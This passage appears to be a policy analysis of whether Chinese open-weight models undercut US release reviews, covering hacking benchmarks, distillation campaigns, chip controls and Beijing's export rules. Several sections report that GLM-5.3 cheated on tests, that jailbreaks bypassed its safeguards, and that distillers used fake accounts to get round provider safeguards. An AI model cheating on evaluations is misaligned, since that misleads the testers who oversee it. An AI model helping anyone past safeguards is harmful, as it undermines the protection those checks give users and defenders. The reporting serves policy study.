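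Developers' own figures usually show a smaller gap. DeepSeek's benchmark results put V4 Pro about level with American models released only two months earlier. DeepSeek's technical paper puts it further back, roughly 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included tests that are not public, so developers had less opportunity to train for them. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96, but only 44 per cent on PortBench, where GPT-5.5 scored 78.

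Zhipu similarly claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability falls between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to common benchmarks to the detriment of its wider abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as another possible reason for the uneven results.

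It is also unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking ability was narrower than in 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. A September report from Mozilla also estimated four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. UK AISI warns against projecting its result forward, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps.

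### Whether testers underestimate open-weight models

Anyone can adapt an open-weight model for a particular purpose, so a determined attacker might get more out of it than a government tester does. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not customise its set-up for them. Small changes in set-up can affect results, as when CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Zhipu had supplied. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 was also narrower than the institutes' usual work because hosting constraints limited which tests they could run. The estimate of the model's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone.

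GLM-5.3 is better evidence for the objection. Zhipu says it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and got every gain from post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026)). By the company's figures, the ExploitBench score more than doubled in the two months between the releases. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the new model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports. The June tests of GLM-5.2 therefore showed much less capability than Zhipu could get from the same base model by August. A state might be able to repeat that training, though few criminals could.

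Tests by the security company Irregular also found fast progress and a remaining gap. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved any challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of these challenges, but that it solved none in a harder set that required finding new flaws in real software. Irregular thinks Kimi K3 trails the best closed models mainly in reliability over long operations, and less in security knowledge.

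In October, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). GLM-5.3 also violated instructions in separate tests. The headline of Pogorelec (2026), *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes cheating that would lead testers to overestimate the model if they missed it.

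### Whether a downloadable model has matched Mythos Preview

GLM-5.3 has come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but the independent evidence does not establish that it is equal overall. Zhipu reported 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, and CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2. Government testers' own scores for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark differed by about as much, with 21.4 in one report and 24 in another. Zhipu also reported 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, against 83.8 for Anthropic's later Mythos 5, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Both GLM-5.3 scores are the developer's own results on public benchmarks, and results of that kind had made V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 look better than CAISI later found them to be.

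Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start before similarly capable models reached attackers, and it says such models "have now arrived" (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, and wants mandatory testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But other researchers have confirmed the central ability, which is to build a complete exploit without human help. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing each, using security fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet delivered to users. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending (*GLM 5.3 превращает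 исправления в уязвимости*, 2026).

Epoch's index is the main evidence against parity. Its lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with the US frontier of January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview. But CAISI had already placed the much weaker GLM-5.2 at the February level, so the two scales are inconsistent, and the index alone can't settle whether there is parity.

If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview at building exploits, catching up took a little over four months, from 7 April to 14 August. The frontier had moved by then. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 trailed both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench in Zhipu's own tests. There is less evidence for comparing models on long attacks. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises UK AISI's test, in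 which Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Kimi K3 fell short of both figures.

### Safeguards and biology

A comparison of raw ability can understate how useful a Chinese model is to an attacker. CAISI tested the American models' hacking ability with their outer filters off, but the public gets them with the filters on. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. An attacker who cannot get past the safeguards may be able to do more with an older or weaker model.

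CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, including when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, but it never refused to develop an exploit when nobody stated a harmful purpose. It resisted attempts by outsiders to hijack it better than other Chinese open-weight models did. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. All these results are for the models as their developers released them, with their refusals intact.

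The first premise is much less well supported for biological weapons than for hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is evidence of willingness to help but little evidence of ability. GLM-5.2 also scored 74.5 per cent on a test of expert-level scientific reasoning, against 83.0 for Mythos Preview. That test covers physics and chemistry as well as biology, and a good score does not show that a model could help someone make a pathogen. UK AISI says that its hacking results do not carry over to other abilities.

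### What the models cost to run

Chinese models are often much cheaper for the same work. At advertised prices, a full-length run of The Last Ones cost UK AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. UK AISI estimates that the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro. CAISI found a smaller advantage when it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a low-priced American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent more.

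These are prices for renting a model from a company that hosts it. Running a private copy requires powerful hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and stores them at four bits each, so the weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, not counting working memory. CAISI ran even the much smaller GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud.

Low prices make an unreliable model more dangerous, because an attacker who succeeds one time in ten can afford to keep trying. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert the defenders. For ordinary customers, reliability at the hardest tasks may not matter much. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving American adoption of Chinese models.

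### What unreleased American models do to the gap

Published estimates of the lag compare Chinese models with American models that companies have released publicly. CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro therefore left out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but offered only to selected organisations. Tech Jacks Solutions says that developers of closed models generally have new capabilities well before they release them.

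For release approval, the lag should be measured from the day the American model is ready, because that is when a government could begin to hold it back. Suppose a US company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company publishes equally capable weights in August. The published lag is four months, but the lag from when the American model was ready is seven. By this measure, GLM-5.3 came more than four months after Mythos Preview even if the two are equally capable, because Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it. Chinese companies also finish their models before publishing them, so the gap between the laboratories could be larger or smaller than the published one.

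Government holds on US model releases would make the published lag even less reliable. If the US government delayed the best American model by three months, the next Chinese model would appear three months closer to the public frontier without being any better.

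## Whether holding back US models also slows Chinese ones

Chinese developers appear to depend on American models as a group more than on any one of them. If so, holding back a single company's model would delay its Chinese equivalent only a little, while holding back all the leading models would delay it more. Chinese developers also depend on American chips, and limits on those chips slow them down whether or not Washington holds back any model.

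### Independent and dependent followers

An independent follower is a developer that would reach a given capability on the same date whether or not an American company released a model with it. A dependent follower can't start catching up until it gets access to that model. Most developers probably fall between the two.

Suppose a Chinese developer without any access to an American model would need R months from the day the model is ready to match it, and a developer with access would need C months from the day it could start training on the model's answers. If the government holds the model for D months, the Chinese equivalent arrives after R months or D + C months, whichever comes first. The hold then keeps the capability from the public for D or R months, whichever is shorter.

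The simple version of the bypass argument uses the observed lag in place of R, which is correct only if the Chinese developer is independent. Suppose the observed lag is four months and the government holds a model for six months. If the developer is independent, R is also four months, so the Chinese weights arrive in month four and the last two months of the hold achieve nothing. But if the lag is four months only because the developer trains on American models' answers, R might be ten months, and the hold would work for all six. An outright refusal would keep the capability from the public for four months in the first case and ten in the second.

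Nobody can observe R directly while Chinese developers have access to American models. R also depends on which other models they can use, because a developer shut out of one company's model may learn most of what it needs from another company's.

### How distillation works

A developer distils a stronger model, the teacher, by collecting its answers to many tasks and training a student model on them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The developer can also use the teacher to write tasks for the student or to grade its attempts, and then use the grades to reinforce what worked.

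Answers are most useful for distillation when they include the teacher model's reasoning, because the student model can then learn the intermediate steps. American companies therefore try to hide the reasoning, and Anthropic's Claude models now show only a summary of it. Distillation saves a developer much of the cost of finding out what good answers look like, but the developer still needs a capable base model and the chips to train it.

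### What American companies and officials allege

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the alleged campaigns ran through fake accounts and resellers. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger figures and also named Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

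| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not given separately |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Not given separately |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
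| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

These counts don't measure how much the student models learned. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already harvested. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi models. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training, but it may have used others only to answer customers.

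Other American companies have made similar complaints. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini model, according to Computer Weekly. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Earlier that month, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had issued a joint advisory calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. The advisory covered six companies and dated their campaigns back to at least late 2024, according to Caixin Global (2026).

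The Chinese embassy in Washington has denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to intellectual property, TechRadar reports. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, says that distillation is common across the industry and that the charge is an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is common, but that does not answer the allegation about fake accounts. American companies also face accusations of taking other people's work to train their models.

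Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, so evidence from the Chinese side is valuable. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output to train Chinese ones (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026)). This is strong evidence that the practice is widespread. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much of China's progress the practice explains.

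### What distillation can transfer

Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains in coding, reasoning and long tasks from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies harvested. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contained little about either, because better general reasoning helps with nearly everything. Anthropic gave no figures for these experiments, and it has an interest in the conclusion.

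The history of the gap gives less support to the idea that distillation drives Chinese progress. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's general index. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up came before or just as the campaigns in the agencies' advisory began, and the gap grew during the following year. Some distillation did happen earlier. Just Security recounts that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting data from OpenAI in 2024. SCSP also warns that convergence does not establish causation, and that benchmark scores cannot separate Chinese engineering from copied ability.

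Kimi K3's uneven results look at first like better evidence. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so answers harvested from Claude would include plenty of programming but few exploits. A model trained on them would do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly at building exploits, as K3 did. The government tested American models without such filters, so it measured an ability that outsiders had little chance to copy.

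This explanation fits the results, but a simpler one is that Moonshot may not have trained K3 much on exploits. Zhipu more than doubled GLM-5.3's score on the same benchmark through post-training alone, so a low score may be weak evidence of where a model's other abilities came from. Anthropic's finding that general reasoning carries over to hacking also seems to conflict with The Decoder's account, although both could be right if it carries over only partly.

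Moonshot may have used Fable late in K3's training, but Fable is unlikely to have been K3's main teacher model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026)). But Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off from 12 June to 1 July, so it was unavailable to the public for more than half of the five weeks before K3's launch on 16 July. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign also describes requests that went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older and less capable line of models.

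Anthropic's account of GLM-5.3 is stronger evidence that distillation can transfer hacking ability. Anthropic says that Zhipu turned public datasets of software flaws into hacking exercises and tried to have Fable solve them. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu switched to another American company's leading model, with Opus 4.6 mainly as a grader. If this is right, some of the post-training gains that Zhipu reported for GLM-5.3 came from American models' answers, and safeguards protected Fable's hacking ability from Zhipu even while the model was on public sale. Where safeguards can do that, holding a model back adds less protection.

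### Computing power

Chip controls work differently from release approval because they slow Chinese developers on every route to a capability, including distillation, which itself takes chips. This gives release approval more time to be useful, but it does not make Chinese progress depend on when American models are released.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The strictest limits cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which OpenAI and Anthropic use to train their best models. Exporting these chips to China requires a licence. Washington has allowed limited exports of an older chip, the H200. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H200, even though it is better than the Chinese chips available to them, to steer demand to domestic chipmakers. China's chip shortage is therefore partly its own choice,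 made to reduce its dependence on foreign chips later.

Chinese companies have had two other ways to get American chips. The first is smuggling. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty (Fortune (2026)). C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also traced restricted chips to China through university purchases and shipments rerouted via Southeast Asia.

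The most prominent case of late 2026 concerned Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Megaspeed went on to import $787 million of Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist over concerns that they were diverting chips to China (Shilov, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, 2026). Days later, loan documents showed that a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed contained a rack of 72 Blackwell chips (The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive had claimed that such racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle. A single rack is far too small to train a frontier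 model, but its presence in Shanghai shows that there is a route for these chips into China.

The second way is to rent chips in data centres abroad, which until recently required no smuggling. Smuggling and renting both make it difficult to compare American and Chinese computing power, because legal sales figures leave out smuggled chips and even a full count of the chips inside China would not include those rented abroad.

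A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large-scale Chinese use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. According to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Data centres in Asia were already approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand.

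A longer gap between releases increases a company's average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose every model a Chinese company publishes matches a closed model four months old. If it publishes every six months, its best model is between four and ten months behind, or seven on average. If it publishes once a year, the average is ten. The lag on release day would still be four months, so most published estimates would show no change. Releases by other Chinese companies in between would reduce the effect.

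Graylin and Rosenwasser consider the chip controls a failure because the gap narrowed while they were in force. SCSP's figures support that narrowing, at least until early 2025. But during those years Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad and query American models through fake accounts with less resistance than they now face. The narrowing is therefore weak evidence of what happens when both become difficult at once.

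### Which kind of follower the evidence suggests

Mythos Preview is the best test so far of whether Chinese developers need access to an American model to catch up with it. Anthropic never offered the model to the public and says it has seen no attempts to distil it. Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to it at building exploits a little over four months after Mythos Preview was announced, which is about the usual lag. Zhipu therefore did not need Mythos Preview to get that close, at least in this ability, but this doesn't show that it can keep up without American models, because it allegedly had help from others in the meantime.

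Delays in Chinese releases after American companies tightened access would suggest that Chinese developers depend on US models. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become increasingly effective, and that the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. However, this evidence comes from a single anonymous source, and GLM-5.5 is roughly four times the size of Zhipu's current models, which would be reason enough for a delay.

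MiniMax acted as if it depended on US models. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This shows that MiniMax wanted to learn from the newest model available, but it might have done nearly as well with the old one.

ByteDance offers a rough comparison, because it is not among the companies that Anthropic has accused of distillation. Its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If ByteDance's models keep pace with those of companies that distil, developing comparable models without distillation probably doesn't take much longer. The comparison would need to allow for differences in money and chips.

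On balance, the evidence suggests that Chinese progress depends partly on American models, and that Chinese developers can largely substitute one American model for another when training on their outputs. If so, a government hold on one company's model would slow Chinese progress only slightly while other American companies' models remained on sale. A hold on every American model above some level of ability could slow it much more. In either case, a 30-day review can delay a Chinese model by at most about a month.

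The lag in 2027 will be informative but hard to interpret, because the chip rule and the stronger safeguards took effect at about the same time. If developers with plenty of chips also slowed down, that would suggest access to American models had mattered.

### What Chinese developers can do without access

Chinese developers may also learn to manage without American models because of the restrictions, which would shorten R over time. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the chip controls had a similar effect by forcing China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. Zhipu's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November while GLM-5.5 was late, may be an example. It is built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and Zhipu says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

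US experts disagree about how long the benefits of past distillation will last. Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil. CNAS has the better argument about abilities already acquired, because a developer that loses access to an American model keeps the model it trained through distillation and can use it to write and grade training tasks for the next one. Kratsios may still be right about the pace of later improvement. Access is also unlikely to disappear completely. Some developers buy saved conversations from resellers, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies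 warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers that trade much harder to stop than direct campaigns.

A rival can also learn from a model without using it. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could build working exploits, and government testers published its scores, every other developer learned that the ability was achievable and which tests to aim for. Hacking is especially easy to pursue independently because a computer can check whether an exploit works, so a model can improve by trial and error on public flaws without a stronger model to learn from. Dangerous biology has no check that is as easy to run, so developing that ability independently probably takes longer. The government could slow this learning by keeping its test results secret, but the people who defend computer systems need those results to know what to prepare for.

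## Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing their best models

A Chinese company that matches a restricted American model undermines the restriction only if it also publishes the weights. Several leading Chinese developers were still publishing theirs in autumn 2026, for commercial reasons that may not last. The Chinese government can stop them. In October it began requiring companies to register some releases in advance, and the first two reported registrations were completed within a week.

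### Why companies give their models away

Publishing weights is a cheap way for a little-known company to win users abroad. A foreign business that won't send its data to servers in China can run the model on its own machines, and developers who adapt the model bring in more users. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes this as a feedback loop. By March 2026, developers had derived more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen.

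A shortage of chips gives Chinese companies a further reason to publish their models' weights. As Webster points out, they have to divide their chips between training the next model and answering customers' requests. Once a company has published the weights, others can serve the model on their own hardware. The developer loses fees from customers who use those other providers, but it might not have had the chips to serve them. Tighter US chip controls could therefore make Chinese companies keener to publish, even while slowing their training.

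Webster adds that DeepSeek's success showed other startups how much attention an open release can attract when they are looking for investors and staff.

Companies can also earn money from a free model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes Qwen as a way to draw customers to Alibaba's cloud business, which sells the computing power that users need. Moonshot sells access to its Kimi models, and its revenue from those sales has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3. That is only weak evidence that publishing weights pays, because the new model might have attracted those customers even if Moonshot had kept it closed.

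The Chinese government has encouraged open releases. *Beyond DeepSeek*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), finds that government support substantially helped Chinese open-weight models grow, but may not continue. Open models also help the country's chipmakers, which need popular software that runs on their hardware. Sharma reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on the day it came out.

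On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping called on the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness". Webster warns against treating this as a commitment to open weights. Xi's next point was about security and controllability, and the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 plan that predates large language models. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

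### What they have released

A company can publish its flagship model and still protect some of its income, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute K3, subject to two commercial conditions. TechInformed reports that large companies selling hosted access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that products above certain levels of users or revenue must carry branding.

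Neither condition applies to internal use, meaning use that does not give anyone else access to the model, its outputs or its capabilities. The licence protects Moonshot's sales but does almost nothing to prevent misuse, because an attacker who runs a private copy would probably be exempt.

The eleven days between launching the service and releasing the weights make little difference to the bypass argument when the capability lag is four months or more. A much longer gap would matter. If a company matched an American model after four months but waited a year to publish the weights, anyone who needed a private copy would wait sixteen months. Even a short gap helps safety somewhat, because the developer can still withdraw the model if someone finds a serious danger. CAISI and UK AISI tested K3 before Moonshot released the weights.

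Zhipu, which had released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The weights were public within ten weeks, by 22 October, when EconoTimes published *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

Some leading Chinese models are closed. Alibaba has published many Qwen models, but it offered Qwen3-Max, its flagship of late 2025, only as a service. Premise 2 of the bypass argument therefore depends on a few companies, above all Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek, rather than on a general Chinese practice.

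### Why companies might stop

The commercial case for publishing gets weaker as a company's models improve. A company that trails its rivals loses little revenue by publishing, because few customers would have paid for its model. Customers would pay for one of the best models, but once it is published, other companies can host it and sell access cheaply because they did not pay to train it. Zhipu has raised billions of dollars in a share sale, and its shareholders will expect a return. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but later kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed.

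However, one capable company is enough to supply the weights. Suppose five Chinese companies are within a few months of one another, and each has an even chance of withholding the weights of its next flagship model. If they decide independently, the chance that all five withhold them is one in 32. The real chance is higher because their decisions would be linked by similar investors and the same chip shortage. But a company that keeps publishing when its rivals stop can pick up the users they leave behind. A government ban is a greater threat to premise 2 because it would apply to all five at once.

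Many observers expect the Communist Party to clamp down once it fears that dissidents will use downloaded models. Webster thinks this is unlikely. People in China must pass several layers of identity checks before they can reach a large audience online, and developers train some political censorship into the weights. The hardware to run the most capable models at full capacity can also cost millions of dollars. Webster finds it more plausible that cyberattacks on Chinese interests would lead to a clampdown, but in August he judged that the risk was evidently not yet great enough to cause one.

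### Rules for AI services inside China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They require providers of public AI services to complete a security assessment and a filing if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

These rules cover services for the public in mainland China and expressly exclude companies and researchers that develop generative AI without offering it to the public there. A company that only posted weights on a foreign website would therefore not need to file. Most large developers also run a service in China, so their models go through the filing process anyway, but that process gives the government no clear legal power over whether they publish the weights.

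The process also has a different purpose from American pre-release review. Webster says China's rules for domestic AI services are especially well developed on political censorship and monitoring. A model could satisfy them and still be very useful to someone attacking a foreign hospital.

### How export rules came to cover weights

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies at the talks, which also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* reports that the talks covered both closed and open-weight models, including some unreleased ones.

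The reports point to two motives. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a Washington think tank, emphasises growing concern about what Chinese models can do in cyberattacks. The penalties for theft suggest Beijing also wanted to keep valuable technology in China. Companies reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and limit their reach abroad (TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*).

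On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The official announcement, 商务部 (2026), invited comments until 15 November. From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, it also requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before exporting a listed technology, even if the export is already under way.

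The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. It then gives details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value. These details make sense for a sale to one buyer, but officials would learn little from them about a public release, which has no single recipient or destination. The main items in the announcement also do not include any safety test results.

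Under the revised catalogue, companies could not export banned technologies and would need a licence to export restricted ones. Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that the restricted group could include models with at least 2 trillion weights or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and restrict exports of those trained on the less sensitive "important data".

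In a set of questions and answers, 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry includes publishing AI technology openly among the exports that would qualify for an automatic licence. It expects to grant these licences almost as soon as a company applies. The ministry therefore regards publishing a restricted model's weights as an export, so the rules apply to more than services inside China.

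| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the October draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | Not a technology export |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| On the developer's own cloud abroad | Export that can qualify for an automatic licence |
| On other servers abroad | Export that needs a licence |
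| As newly published weights | Export that qualifies for an automatic licence |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The Chinese draft requires at least some paperwork before a company publishes the weights of its most advanced models, but doesn't restrict access to closed models. In this respect it is the reverse of the American approach, which has restricted closed models and exempted open ones.

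The size threshold would cover some leading open-weight models but not others. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would have been above it, but its weights are already public. GLM-5.3 is far better than K3 at building exploits, but it has only about a quarter as many weights and would be below the threshold. The draft could restrict a model of that size only because of its capabilities or training data.

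How officials classify hacking ability could matter more than a model's size. The draft would restrict technology that uses AI to help find software flaws and ban technology that uses AI to generate malicious code. The ministry wants these limits because hostile groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure, which is also a main reason for American review. General-purpose models can still qualify for automatic licences if the ban covers only tools built to write malware, but Chinese companies could no longer publish their best models if officials applied it to any model that can build a working exploit.

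### Whether Beijing will use its power

Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is still allowing open models but making clear that it can cut off the supply. On this view, the October draft creates a legal way to block releases, which officials are not using for now but will use when a model becomes dangerous enough. They could do this without a new law by treating a model as banned technology, making the licence less automatic, or simply telling companies to wait. Webster believes the government could always have stopped releases by legal or other means.

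Others could reasonably expect China to keep allowing developers to publish their best models. Published models bring Chinese companies users and prestige, help domestic chipmakers, and put pressure on American rivals' prices. The damage from misuse may also fall mainly on other countries. The draft's final form partly supports this view, because its exemptions for open releases are more generous than the July reports had suggested. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that officials revised the AI entries in response to companies' concerns.

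If Beijing intends to stop companies from publishing weights once models become dangerous enough, then as Chinese models improve, the most capable ones should start to be offered only as services, probably by several companies at about the same time. If the benefits of openness outweigh the danger for Beijing, licences should remain quick and automatic even for models that are very good at hacking.

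The evidence so far fits continued openness better, although neither view predicted a ban in 2026. The CCTV-linked account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open releases and overseas licensing. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the report came out on 22 October, six days after the new duty began. The account wanted to calm fears of a ban, so it had reason to pick reassuring cases. But a government that wanted to slow releases could easily have kept both companies waiting.

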